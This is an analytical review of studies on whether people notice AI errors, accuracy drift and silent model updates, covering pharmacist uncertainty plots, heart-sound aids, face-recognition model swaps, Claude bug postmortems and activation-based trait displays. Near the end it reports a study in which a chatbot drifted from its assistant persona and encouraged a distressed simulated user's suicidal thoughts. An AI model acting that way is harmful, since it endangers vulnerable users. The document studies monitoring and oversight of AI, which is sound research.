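(The checks without AI used different images, and the figures in that column are averages over all wrong drugs and all right drugs.)

Lester and colleagues conclude that the plot protected pharmacists against approving a wrong drug, but the evidence is very thin. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so 83.3% and 76.7% represent 25 and 23 catches out of 30. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +27 points, even if all the decisions were independent. The plot also gave no warning in these cases. It showed high certainty when the AI approved the wrong drug, according to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), which analysed trust ratings from the same trial.

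There is better evidence that pharmacists with the plot rejected more good bottles. When the AI correctly approved a bottle, they rejected it 5.9% of the time (about 53 of 900 decisions), compared with 0.8% (about 7 of 900) without the plot. The plots for these bottles were solid green, so displayed uncertainty cannot explain the extra rejections. Lester and colleagues suggest that the plot reminded pharmacists that the AI could be wrong. But with fifteen people in each group, a few unusually cautious pharmacists could also account for much of the difference.

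Across the four situations, pharmacists rejected 95.0% of wrong drugs and 7.6% of right ones when they had the plot. Without it, they rejected 90.5% of wrong drugs and 4.6% of right ones. These rates give almost the same sensitivity (d′), about 3.1 with the plot and 3.0 without. The plot seems to have made pharmacists more willing to reject bottles, but not much better at telling right drugs from wrong ones.

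This trade-off may be worthwhile when a missed error can put a patient in hospital. In the test, each extra wrong drug caught came with about two needless rejections. But 24% of the test bottles held the wrong drug, whereas Lester and colleagues cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5%. If pharmacists behaved the same way at that rate, each extra catch would come with about 44 needless rejections. The true number could well be lower, because the model gives fewer false warnings in ordinary use than it did in the test.

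The plot also affected trust, which pharmacists rated after learning whether each bottle was correctly filled. When the AI approved a wrong drug, trust fell further among pharmacists who had seen the plot, presumably because the AI had appeared so confident. When it correctly rejected a wrong drug, trust fell among pharmacists who had seen the plot but rose among those who hadn't. The plot showed a wide spread in 16 of these 22 correct rejections, so the AI lost trust when it was right but had low confidence, as in the betting game.

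It is unclear whether the plot saves time. Pharmacists with the plot decided 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster than those with only the boxes, depending on the situation. But *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tracked eye movements in the same trial, found that those with the plot looked longer at the drug images.

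Another option is to show the AI's advice only when it disagrees with the pharmacist. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) tested this with 50 pharmacists in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*. Trust fell most when the AI challenged a correct decision. They did not report how many errors the pharmacists caught. This design also cannot help when the AI and the pharmacist both approve the wrong drug, because no advice appears.

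### A bare score or a statement of where the model errs

A developer can also tell users how often the AI is right on similar cases. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared this with showing a confidence score alone. Their 272 participants judged whether people in California earned more than $80,000, given details such as age, education and working hours. They did ten practice cases and then forty that counted towards a bonus, learning after each one whether they had been right. The AI was a real model that was right 80% of the time.

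One group saw only the AI's answer, and another also learned beforehand that the AI was 80% accurate. A third saw a confidence score with each answer. A fourth saw the AI's accuracy for "similar individuals", based on a second model that the researchers trained to find the kinds of people the AI got wrong. A control group worked without AI.

The AI was wrong on eight of the forty cases. The score and the similar-case accuracy were both appropriately low (below 80%) on four of them and misleadingly high on the other four. The table shows how often a typical participant (a 37-year-old with an average practice score) would follow the AI, calculated from the published regression coefficients.

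| Display | AI right | AI wrong, fair warning | AI wrong, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 93% | 62% | 84% |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 94% | 70% | 88% |
| Answer and confidence score | 96% | 50% | 94% |
| Answer and accuracy on similar people | 97% | 48% | 91% |

Both case-by-case displays helped people reject wrong answers that came with a warning, but made them more likely to accept overconfident ones. The two effects nearly cancel, so the typical participant would follow about 5.9 of eight wrong answers with no extra information, 5.8 with the score and 5.6 with the similar-case accuracy. Behzad and colleagues found no significant difference between the displays in how often people followed wrong answers overall.

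People accepted more of the AI's right answers when they saw either the score or the similar-case accuracy, which explains most of the improvement in their results. People without AI judged 78.0% of cases correctly, compared with 79.0% for those who saw only the AI's answer, 82.5% with the score and 81.5% with the similar-case accuracy. The statement of overall accuracy did not significantly change how often people followed wrong answers of either type.

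This is stronger evidence about confident errors than the puzzles or the workplace problems provide, because every group saw the same cases and only the display differed. Participants in the "answer only" row never saw a score, yet they followed the overconfident errors 22 points more often than the other errors, probably because the wrong answers in those cases also looked more convincing to people. In a study that compared only confident and unconfident errors, that gap would have looked like an effect of the score.

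People followed overconfident errors slightly less often when shown similar-case accuracy than when shown the score, but the difference was not significant. The study also could not show whether one display gives better warnings, because Behzad and colleagues chose cases on which the two agreed. In practice, the second model might flag errors that the score misses, or it might miss more errors than the score does, since it was only 66% accurate at predicting whether the first model would be right.

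The uncertainty plot had a different drawback from these two displays, as pharmacists who saw it rejected more of the AI's correct approvals. This difference may be due more to the tasks than to the displays. Pharmacists can check the AI's answer by comparing two photos, and they fear sending out the wrong drug. In the income task, nobody can check a stranger's income from a table, and neither kind of mistake is worse than the other. A fair comparison would randomly assign the three displays to people doing the same task, with far more than two confident errors each.

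General warnings about a model's weaknesses seem to do less than case-by-case information. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave 418 people in the UK one of five introductions to an AI that assesses photos of skin lesions for melanoma. One introduction showed that slight blurring, rotation or changes in brightness could greatly alter the AI's prediction. Participants then rated their trust in 15 predictions and estimated the predictions' accuracy, without learning the true diagnoses. The warning changed these ratings compared with an introduction that had no examples, but it brought them closer to the AI's actual performance on only some measures. It did not significantly affect trust in the system as a whole once the analysis accounted for differences between participants, such as their general tendency to trust AI.

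Ventura and colleagues found no sign that people's trust became more accurate over the 15 cases. The set of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust in each case and the AI's actual performance, while the introduction added about 3%. They take this to mean that participants picked up on the quality of the predictions. But the AI's accuracy differed between the sets, so the gap would vary even if everyone gave identical ratings. The set of cases explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. The study did not ask participants to accept or reject a diagnosis, so it cannot show whether the warning would have stopped anyone from following a confident error.

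## A diagnostic aid that becomes less accurate without notice

Unlike a miscalibrated score, a diagnostic aid's loss of accuracy is not visible on the screen. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI outputs, but BMJ Future Health (2026) points out that this safeguard assumes clinicians can reliably detect errors.

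Schlicker and colleagues tested that assumption with 48 physicians, 18 of them medical students in their final year. Participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal (containing a murmur or similar noise). They also saw two visualisations of each sound and an AI recommendation. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%. In fact, the experimenters had set the recommendations themselves and made them less accurate after every ten recordings. Half of the recordings in each block of ten were abnormal.

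| Block of ten recordings | AI accuracy | Normal sounds called abnormal | Abnormal sounds called normal | Total called abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the last block, the pictures also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign that the system had broken.

One group of 24 saw the AI's recommendation before hearing the sound. The other 24 classified the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. This second procedure, called cognitive forcing, is meant to make people think for themselves before advice can sway them. The published procedure includes no feedback on whether answers were right.

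### Who noticed, and what it cost

After the task, six participants (12.5%), three from each group, reported that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) reported a decline, ten who had seen the advice first and eight who had judged first. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 6–25% and 25–52%. Even at the upper end of the second interval, about half of such participants would miss a decline that ended in ten wrong recommendations in a row.

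The direct question may have prompted some of the 18 to report a change, and the study had no comparison group with a stable AI to show how many. Detection time is also unknown because participants reported changes only at the end.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants must have rejected 58% of the recommendations and followed 42%. Even if the 18 who reported that the AI had got worse rejected all ten recommendations, the other 30 must have rejected a third of theirs on average. Those 30 avoided some errors without noticing, or at least without reporting, the decline.

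From the second block onward, participants with advice did worse than the judge-first group did alone. This fits a rule of thumb, cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, that an aid less than about 70–75% accurate can be worse than none.

Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice, a form of cognitive forcing, did not protect people from the AI's decline in accuracy. In the last block, people who judged first got 52.1% correct, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the advice first. Every time they switched to the AI's answer in that block, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The 12.5-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to +27 points, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, so it is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm but better evidence against a large benefit.

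### Why trust and self-confidence fell

After ten consecutive wrong recommendations, average trust in the AI had fallen from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, where 3 means "neutral".

Different changes in individual ratings could have produced this drop in the average. If the 18 people who reported a decline when asked had each lowered their rating by one point, and nobody else had changed theirs, the average would have fallen by 0.375, almost exactly the observed amount. It would also have fallen by about that much if everyone had become slightly warier without knowing why.

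Trust can fall even when an AI is becoming more accurate. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues in which an aid's accuracy either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50% over 300 trials. Trust declined in both groups. Tiredness, boredom or the discovery that an aid is imperfect could lower trust, so a lower rating does not show that someone has noticed a change in accuracy.

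Participants' confidence in their own classifications also fell, from 3.39 to 3.04. In the group that judged first, confidence fell even in ratings given before they saw the advice, although their unassisted accuracy did not decline significantly. The mismatched pictures cannot fully explain this drop, because it had already appeared by the third block.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. A calculation shows why this would be reasonable. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and makes errors independently of it. Out of 100 recordings, the physician would expect

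- the AI to be right and the physician wrong on 0.96 × 0.20 × 100 = 19.2
- the physician to be right and the AI wrong on 0.80 × 0.04 × 100 = 3.2

When the physician and the AI disagree, the AI would therefore be right six times out of seven. A physician who considers each case separately should usually conclude that they made the error, and each further disagreement gives them more reason to lose confidence in their own judgment.

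This physician could detect the fault only by counting disagreements. They would expect to disagree with the AI on about two in every ten recordings, but would disagree on about eight in the last block. If the AI were still 96% accurate, eight or more disagreements in ten would happen by chance about once in 5,500 blocks. However, unless the physician knew their own accuracy, they could not rule out that the recordings had become harder. Participants rated their skill at listening to hearts at 3 out of 5 on average, and 46% had no professional experience.

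A false accuracy figure can affect people's choices too. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), participants agreed more with a 60%-accurate AI when the researchers described it as 90% accurate. But they agreed more with a truly 90%-accurate AI even when it was described as 60% accurate, so the stated figure did not fully override their own impressions.

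### A study that concluded people do notice

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, reached the opposite conclusion from Schlicker and colleagues. Their 131 participants either sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether images were real or AI-generated. They first classified 216 images alone, then classified the same images on another day with mock AI advice. The advice was about 90% accurate for the first three blocks of 24 images, fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three, and returned to 90% for the last three.

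Participants rated their trust and distrust five times. The second rating, after the 75% block, showed no clear change. Peters and Scharlau report lower trust and higher distrust at the third rating, after the 60% and 45% blocks, and neither recovered when the advice improved. They take this as evidence that people notice when advice gets worse, but acknowledge that they never asked participants to assess its quality.

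The paper is also inconsistent about whether trust fell or rose. Its results section and conclusion describe a fall, but its abstract describes a rise. The published regression coefficients also indicate a rise, unless Peters and Scharlau coded the ratings in reverse. Their data are public, so other researchers can check.

| | Schlicker and colleagues | Peters and Scharlau |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 48 physicians and final-year students | 131 university students and online participants |
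| Task | Heart sounds | Shapes or images |
| Decisions with advice | 40 | 216 |
| Decisions before the decline | 10 | 72 |
| AI accuracy | 90%, 60%, 50%, 0% | 90%, then 75%, 60%, 45%, then 90% |
| Description of the AI | 96% accurate | Very good, with some errors |
| Feedback in the main task | None described | None described |
| Evidence of noticing | Reports after the task | Trust and distrust ratings during it |

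Most of the disagreement probably comes from the last row. The physicians' trust also fell significantly, so by Peters and Scharlau's standard they noticed too. If Peters and Scharlau had asked their participants what had changed, many might have had no answer. The two groups also agreed with the AI at similar rates when it was wrong, 45% for Peters and Scharlau's participants over the whole session and 42% for the physicians in their last block.

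The physicians seemed to notice less even though their AI's accuracy fell faster and further and never recovered, which should have made the fault easier to spot. However, they had only ten recommendations from which to learn what normal performance looked like, while Peters and Scharlau's participants had 72. Those participants also had more time to become suspicious, as they saw about 29 wrong recommendations during the three bad blocks, compared with 20 in the physicians' entire session.

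The tasks may also have contributed. Someone who has learned a rule for sorting shapes can be certain that a recommendation is wrong, while someone listening for a faint murmur has more room for self-doubt. But many participants never fully learned the rule, and real faces can be very hard to tell from generated ones, so this advantage was probably limited.

Neither study describes giving feedback during the main task, so feedback does not distinguish them. It might have helped in both, but other experiments suggest that trust ratings would not necessarily show it. When Holland and colleagues lowered an aid's accuracy from 100% to 50% without feedback, trust did not change significantly, although participants' tendency to switch to the aid's answers followed its accuracy. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) ran a similar test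 but gave 80 people the right answer after every trial. Trust still did not follow the aid's accuracy. People who started with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even as its accuracy fell to chance.

People can adjust their decisions more than their trust. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*, had 100 people solve thirty chess puzzles with AI advice. In one group, the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% after the twentieth puzzle. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, found that this group's share of good moves fell from 69.6% to 20.8% over the next five puzzles. The moves they chose before seeing advice showed no comparable drop. Their share of good moves rose to 32.8% in the last five puzzles, so they began to protect themselves from bad advice within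 ten puzzles, but only partly.

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) avoids two weaknesses of the other studies by asking directly about change and including a group whose system stayed the same. About 150 people rated how much a system's accuracy had changed over several rounds. Those who saw a decline rated the change about half a standard deviation lower than those who saw constant accuracy. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the decline would give the lower rating about 64% of the time. People could detect the decline as a group, but an individual's answer was not much better than a guess. The difference in ratings between those who saw rising accuracy and those who saw constant accuracy was nearly three times as large.

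Researchers could settle the disagreement by randomly assigning physicians to an aid with stable or declining accuracy, collecting trust ratings during the task and asking everyone afterwards whether the aid had changed. This would show how often physicians report a change in a stable aid, and whether the physicians who lose trust are the ones who notice the decline.

### What an interface could show

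Physicians had to infer the decline from their own uncertain judgements, but software can count errors directly once the true diagnoses are known. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe a simple rule for a drift alarm:

recent accuracy < accuracy in validation − threshold

Suppose the validation accuracy is 96%, the threshold is five points, and the software checks each set of 50 confirmed diagnoses. The alarm then sounds at five or more errors, when accuracy is below 91%. An aid that is still 96% accurate will trigger it in about 5% of sets by chance. The chance of an alarm in any one set rises to 57% if accuracy has dropped to 90%, and an alarm is almost certain if accuracy has dropped to 60%. A larger set or a higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but a larger set takes longer to collect and a higher threshold misses smaller declines.

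In the heart-sound experiment, a running count of errors over just ten cases would have exposed the fault. The AI made four errors in the second block, and a system that is 96% accurate would make four or more errors in fewer than one in 2,000 sets of ten cases. Showing physicians the AI's recent accuracy could therefore have alerted them halfway through the session, before the worst errors.

In a hospital, confirmed diagnoses may arrive weeks later or not at all, and those that arrive can give a misleading picture of the AI's accuracy. If only patients whom the AI flags as abnormal get a heart scan, the murmurs it misses are never counted. Checking a random sample of all patients would avoid this bias. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal for experts to carry out such audits over time, which would also reduce dependence on busy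 clinicians.

Software can also look for drift without confirmed diagnoses, by comparing the AI's recent outputs with earlier ones. Guan and colleagues list several quantities it could track, including how often the AI gives each answer and how confident it is. But tracking the share of "abnormal" answers would not have helped in the heart-sound experiment, because the AI called six, seven, six and five recordings abnormal in the four blocks. The last block did contain five abnormal recordings, but none of them were among the five the AI called abnormal.

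Drift alarms have also performed poorly in another setting. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether statistical detectors could give early warning when language models lost accuracy during long dialogues, and none passed. A measure of the model's consistency fell, but long after the model had lost most of its accuracy. These results may not carry over to medical imaging or heart sounds, where the inputs and causes of failure are different.

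Real medical drift is also often much slower than in these experiments. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which models predicting hospital deaths remained effective for more than a year before a gradual decline made retraining necessary. In another, models predicting acute kidney injury continued to rank patients well over nine years, but the risks they predicted became less accurate. An alarm that tracked only the ranking would have missed this, and a clinician who joined the hospital halfway through would never have seen how the models originally performed.

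Researchers have tested several ways to help users handle declining or unreliable advice, with little success. Cognitive forcing did not help the physicians, and feedback did not make trust match accuracy in Holland and Neyedli's experiment. Peters and Scharlau told half of their participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The instruction did not clearly reduce the harm from wrong advice, and those who received it gained slightly less from correct advice. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, an exercise meant to help physicians judge how far to trust an AI did not improve their diagnoses. Those who did the exercise overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%.

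That study mentions a warning that is more like a drift alarm. In an earlier drone-simulator experiment, the system warned people who trusted the AI too much as its accuracy fell. Such a warning depends on the user's behaviour as well as the AI's performance, so someone who is already cautious may not receive one.

Some interfaces state the AI's accuracy only once, before first use. Participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of ways to explain AI to users, found accuracy figures helpful for setting expectations, and a few suggested that they need not be shown every time. Showing the figure once is sensible if accuracy is constant, but, as with the physicians' 96%, the figure can become false if accuracy later drops.

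Displays that show clinicians a model's running accuracy are still mostly proposals. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, call for compact charts of a model's performance over time that users can read without interacting with them, but did not test any on users. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor for malfunctions and that interfaces show uncertainty or explanations. Guan and colleagues review statistical methods for detecting drift, but these methods don't show whether a physician would see the alarm, believe it and stop following the model's advice.

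To compare interfaces on this last point, Liu proposes exposing users of each to the same decline and measuring how much of their earlier performance they keep. In the chess experiment, people kept an average of 38.5% of their earlier performance over the ten puzzles after the drop. For a drift alarm, the comparison should also include users whose AI stays accurate but whose alarm sometimes sounds by chance, since they may start to reject good advice or ignore the alarm when it is right.

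## A model replaced without telling users

When a provider replaces a model, the system's behaviour can change overnight, often for the better. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether people can tell. They copied the search page of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website that uses face recognition to help people identify soldiers in old photographs, and had 252 online participants do eight searches each.

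In each search, participants saw a portrait and a ranked list of similar faces. They compared at least three of these with the portrait and marked any that showed the same person. The software randomly used one of two Microsoft face recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021, without showing participants which. From the second search onward, participants rated how different the model seemed from the one in the previous search, on a four-point scale from "very different" to "very similar".

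Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed in 48.87% of 1,764 comparisons, about the rate expected from random guessing. The published percentages imply that the model changed in about 995 comparisons and stayed the same in about 769.

| | Said "different" | Said "same" |
|---|---|---|
| Model changed | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| Model unchanged | 61.6% | 38.4% |

Participants missed 43% of the changes and reported a change in 62% of the comparisons that had none. Sensitivity (d′) was about −0.12, where zero means no ability to tell the two cases apart. The 4.6-point gap between the rows is close to what chance could produce, so it is not good evidence that people perceived changes backwards. Answering "different" every time would have been right 56% of the time.

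People who say "different" more often than "same" will be right more often when the model has changed than when it hasn't, even if they can't tell the models apart. This could explain why Mohanty and colleagues write that participants were better at identifying changes than at noticing when the model had stayed the same. The 57% detection rate alone would have suggested that users notice most silent updates. The false reports of change also show why the heart-sound experiment needed a comparison group.

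### The cues people used and the ones that worked

The number of results was a good cue. The 2017 model returned 378 faces per portrait on average, and the 2021 model returned 20. The 2017 model returned more than 20 faces for 18 of the study's twenty portraits, and the 2021 model did so for three. A participant who said "different" whenever only one of the two searches had more than 20 results would have been right about 78% of the time.

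The comparison screen showed both counts, but the difference between them did not significantly predict what participants said. They may have had good reason to ignore it. Participants got no feedback from which to learn the cut-off of 20, which is easy to choose with hindsight. The 2017 model's counts also ranged from 4 to 849, so a participant could reasonably attribute a big jump to the new portrait.

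In two of the four groups, participants could have identified the model by its speed, because one model always had a 12-second delay while the other took three to five seconds. In the other two groups, the wait was random or the same for both models. Differences in speed did not significantly predict participants' answers.

Participants' answers did depend on how accurate each search had seemed, though the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Its results section links a larger difference in perceived accuracy to more reports of change, which makes sense, but its methods section interprets the same coefficient as making such reports less likely. On average, participants rated the better 2021 model as more accurate than the 2017 model (33.6 versus 18.3 on a scale from −100 to 100), but individual ratings varied widely. The published test statistics imply that a randomly chosen search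 with the 2021 model would get a higher rating than one with the 2017 model only about 58% of the time.

Each face that a participant marked as another view of the same person raised their rating by about 24 points, and each one marked as a different person lowered it by 7. But whether a search returns a match depends on the portrait as well as the model. For four of the twenty portraits, neither model returned a correct match. A participant who moved from an easy portrait to one of these would see the apparent accuracy drop sharply even if the model had not changed.

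Mohanty and colleagues had expected people to notice the changes, partly because of earlier work such as *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023), which studied systems that explain their answers. The face recognition models, by contrast, showed only a confidence score for each face.

### What changed when the model did

Participants worked differently with the 2021 model even though they couldn't identify it. They spent 16.7 seconds less on each search, scrolled through 11.6 fewer results and made one fewer comparison. Much of this difference doesn't depend on noticing the model, because a list of 20 faces takes less scrolling than a list of 378.

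Participants found 62.6% of the correct matches in the 2021 model's results and 56.1% of those in the 2017 model's. When they marked a face as a match, they were right about 81% of the time with either model. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the better model barely improved the performance of person and AI together. Their measure understates the benefit because it counts only the matches that a model returned. The 2017 model returned at least one correct match for 12 of the 20 portraits and the 2021 model for 16, so people could succeed on a third more portraits with the newer model.

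Merely believing that the model had changed made little difference to participants' behavior. Those who reported a change did not significantly alter the number of comparisons they made or the time they spent. They scrolled through about two more results, but the p-value was 0.048, and one such result in four tests could easily occur by chance.

### Why this is not a test of gradual decline

Participants only had to compare each search with the previous one, whose details were still on the screen, and the interface asked them to do so every time. Both models also stayed the same throughout. When a system slowly becomes less accurate, there may be no visible difference from one day to the next, and users have to remember how it performed weeks ago without being prompted.

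People would not necessarily do worse with a gradual decline, because a long decline produces many errors and someone who has used a system for a year knows it far better than someone who has done eight searches. Judgements did not improve over the seven comparisons, but that is very little practice. The study prompted every report, so it did not measure how many people would mention a change unasked.

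### Ten users who could switch between the models

In April 2023, the real Civil War Photo Sleuth added the 2021 model alongside the old one, with a button to switch between them. Mohanty and colleagues asked ten regular users to investigate ten photos each over two weeks and keep a diary. The users knew which model was new but not how it differed.

Users preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both for 19. Some liked the shorter list of results, while others enjoyed searching through hundreds of faces for a match that might appear far down. One user noticed little difference between the models.

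The users' theories about how the models worked often conflicted. One thought the new model looked at hairstyle first, another that it focused on facial hair, and a third that it focused on the eyes and the shape of the nose. Two believed the old model focused especially on hats. Another decided the new model could read words on the photographs. Two felt the old model was slower, although both models took the same time to return results.

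So even users who know a model has changed, and can compare the versions on the same photo, may not work out what changed. The diary study was too small to show how common each theory is. Users always saw which model was which, so the word "new" may also partly explain why they preferred the new model.

### A month of complaints about Claude

Outside experiments, users sometimes notice unannounced changes, but it can take a long time to confirm that they are right. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. The faults were in the software and servers that run the models. Anthropic had not replaced the models themselves, but users had to detect the faults as they would a replacement, from the answers alone.

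The first bug began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after two more bugs had appeared and complaints had become more frequent. Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025) confirmed on 9 September, about a month after the first complaints, that bugs had degraded the answers. The full account followed on 17 September.

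Anthropic says the early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. To see why, suppose a faulty answer is five times as likely as an ordinary one to prompt a complaint. If 0.8% of answers are faulty, complaints rise by only 3.2%. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system distributed requests made the first bug much more common. At the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. At that rate, complaints would rise by 64%.

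Anthropic's own tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users' reports eventually helped the company isolate the bugs, but a detection rate can't be calculated from complaints or usage logs. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, so many others would have had no fault of this kind to notice.

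Software can sometimes recognise a replaced model from its writing. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tested classifiers that check whether a reply comes from the model a provider claims to be using. One classifier caught 87% of replies when Anthropic's smaller Haiku model replaced Sonnet for a whole conversation, and wrongly flagged about 6–10% of genuine replies. When Haiku replaced Sonnet partway through, the classifier caught 54%. That is still far better than the participants in the photo study did, though they had a different task and no training.

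### Version labels and change notices

Telling users that a model has changed would spare them from guessing, but it can also affect their trust in the model regardless of how it performs. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, had 300 people identify shapes or animals with a mock AI. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 20% and then returned to 80%. Just before the recovery, some participants read that the AI's model had been updated. Those participants ended up trusting the AI more than they had at the start, and about 0.7 points more on a seven-point scale than people who had read no message, although its accuracy was the same for everyone.

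The message arrived just as the AI actually improved, so the experiment cannot show whether a notice would also raise trust in a model that had become worse. The message also acknowledged the participant's lost trust and expressed hope of regaining it, which an ordinary update notice would not do.

Labels can be false as well. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave 162 people one of six language models and a page describing either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. For example, some people used GPT-3.5 but read that it was GPT-5. Before using the model, those with an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those with an understated one. The gap narrowed over three tasks but did not close. (The description of the procedure puts the first survey before the page with the label.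 If that is right, the label cannot have caused the initial gap.)

Morabito and colleagues found that the quality of people's work depended on the model they actually used. The label had no significant effect, though the data do not rule out a modest one. The researchers did not ask participants whether they believed the label, so the study cannot show how many recognized a false one.

A notice may also fail to change what people do. In March 2026, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning Claude Code did before answering and explained the change in a dialog box. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and the company added more notices to show that they could change the setting. Most users kept the new default anyway. They may have missed the notices or preferred faster answers. Anthropic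 restored the higher setting on 7 April.

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that announcing every minor change would overload users, while announcing none leaves them relying on outdated knowledge of the system. They propose a threshold: announce a change only if it is relevant enough to users, such as one large enough to affect when they should trust the output. They have not tested this proposal on users.

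The best evidence supports showing users an example of what changed. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people trained an AI agent to collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five updates, some participants watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw both versions on the grid they had just used correctly kept the old one 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who saw them on a grid where the two versions' scores differed most.

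Another group got only a text notice, but the system installed every update for them, so the study did not test how well a notice alone helps users reject bad updates. The more effective demonstration also requires the developer to know how to score the two versions, which is easy in a game with fixed points. On Civil War Photo Sleuth, the equivalent would be to show an already identified soldier whom only one of the two models can find.

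## A chatbot whose behaviour shifts during a conversation

A chatbot's behaviour can shift during a conversation even without a silent update to the model. In *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), AI-simulated users held long conversations with three open models. The models' internal activity stayed close to their usual assistant character in conversations about coding or editing, but moved away from it when users disclosed emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. In one conversation, the model ended up encouraging a distressed simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

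*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested whether people judge a chatbot more accurately when the interface displays measurements of the model's internal activity. The 246 participants chatted with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and rated it on six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. The study measured how closely these ratings matched the internal measurements. It has no detection rate because the experimenters planted no fault.

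### Turning internal activity into a trait score

A language model represents each word or piece of a word it processes as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Karny and colleagues looked for a direction in these numbers that separates, for example, empathetic replies from unempathetic ones.

The researchers first had another AI model write five pairs of opposing instructions, such as one asking for compassion and another for detachment. Llama answered 40 questions under each of the ten instructions, giving 400 replies, and an AI judge removed those that did not show the intended trait. The researchers then averaged the activations within each reply and averaged these results separately for the empathetic and unempathetic replies. The trait's direction, v, is the empathetic average minus the unempathetic one.

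During a chat, the software takes the activations at the end of the user's latest message, just before the model starts to reply. If a is this list of numbers, the score is

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in a and v. The bottom is the sum of the squared numbers in v.

Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (4, 3) for empathetic replies and (1, −1) for unempathetic ones. The direction is the difference between these averages, (3, 4), and ‖v‖² is 9 + 16 = 25. If the current state is (2, 1), the score is (6 + 4) / 25 = 0.4. If the next message moves the state to (1, −2), the score falls to (3 − 8) / 25 = −0.2.

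Zero has no natural meaning on this raw scale. In the example, the average empathetic reply scores 0.96 and the average unempathetic one −0.04, so a score of 0.4 is slightly closer to the unempathetic average even though it is positive. Karny and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores to run from −1 to +1, using the highest and lowest values from simulated conversations designed to push each trait to its extremes. If the rescaling is linear, zero on the new scale is halfway between those extremes. If the raw extremes were −0.1 and 1.1, for example, the raw score of 0.4 would become about −0.17, and the display would label the chatbot slightly unempathetic.

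### Three displays and two sessions

Each participant had two ten-minute chats, one with an obedient, formal assistant and one with a bold role-playing character, in random order. Before each chat, they read the instructions that defined the character and predicted its scores on six traits, each from −10 to +10. Afterwards they rated the same traits based on what they had seen.

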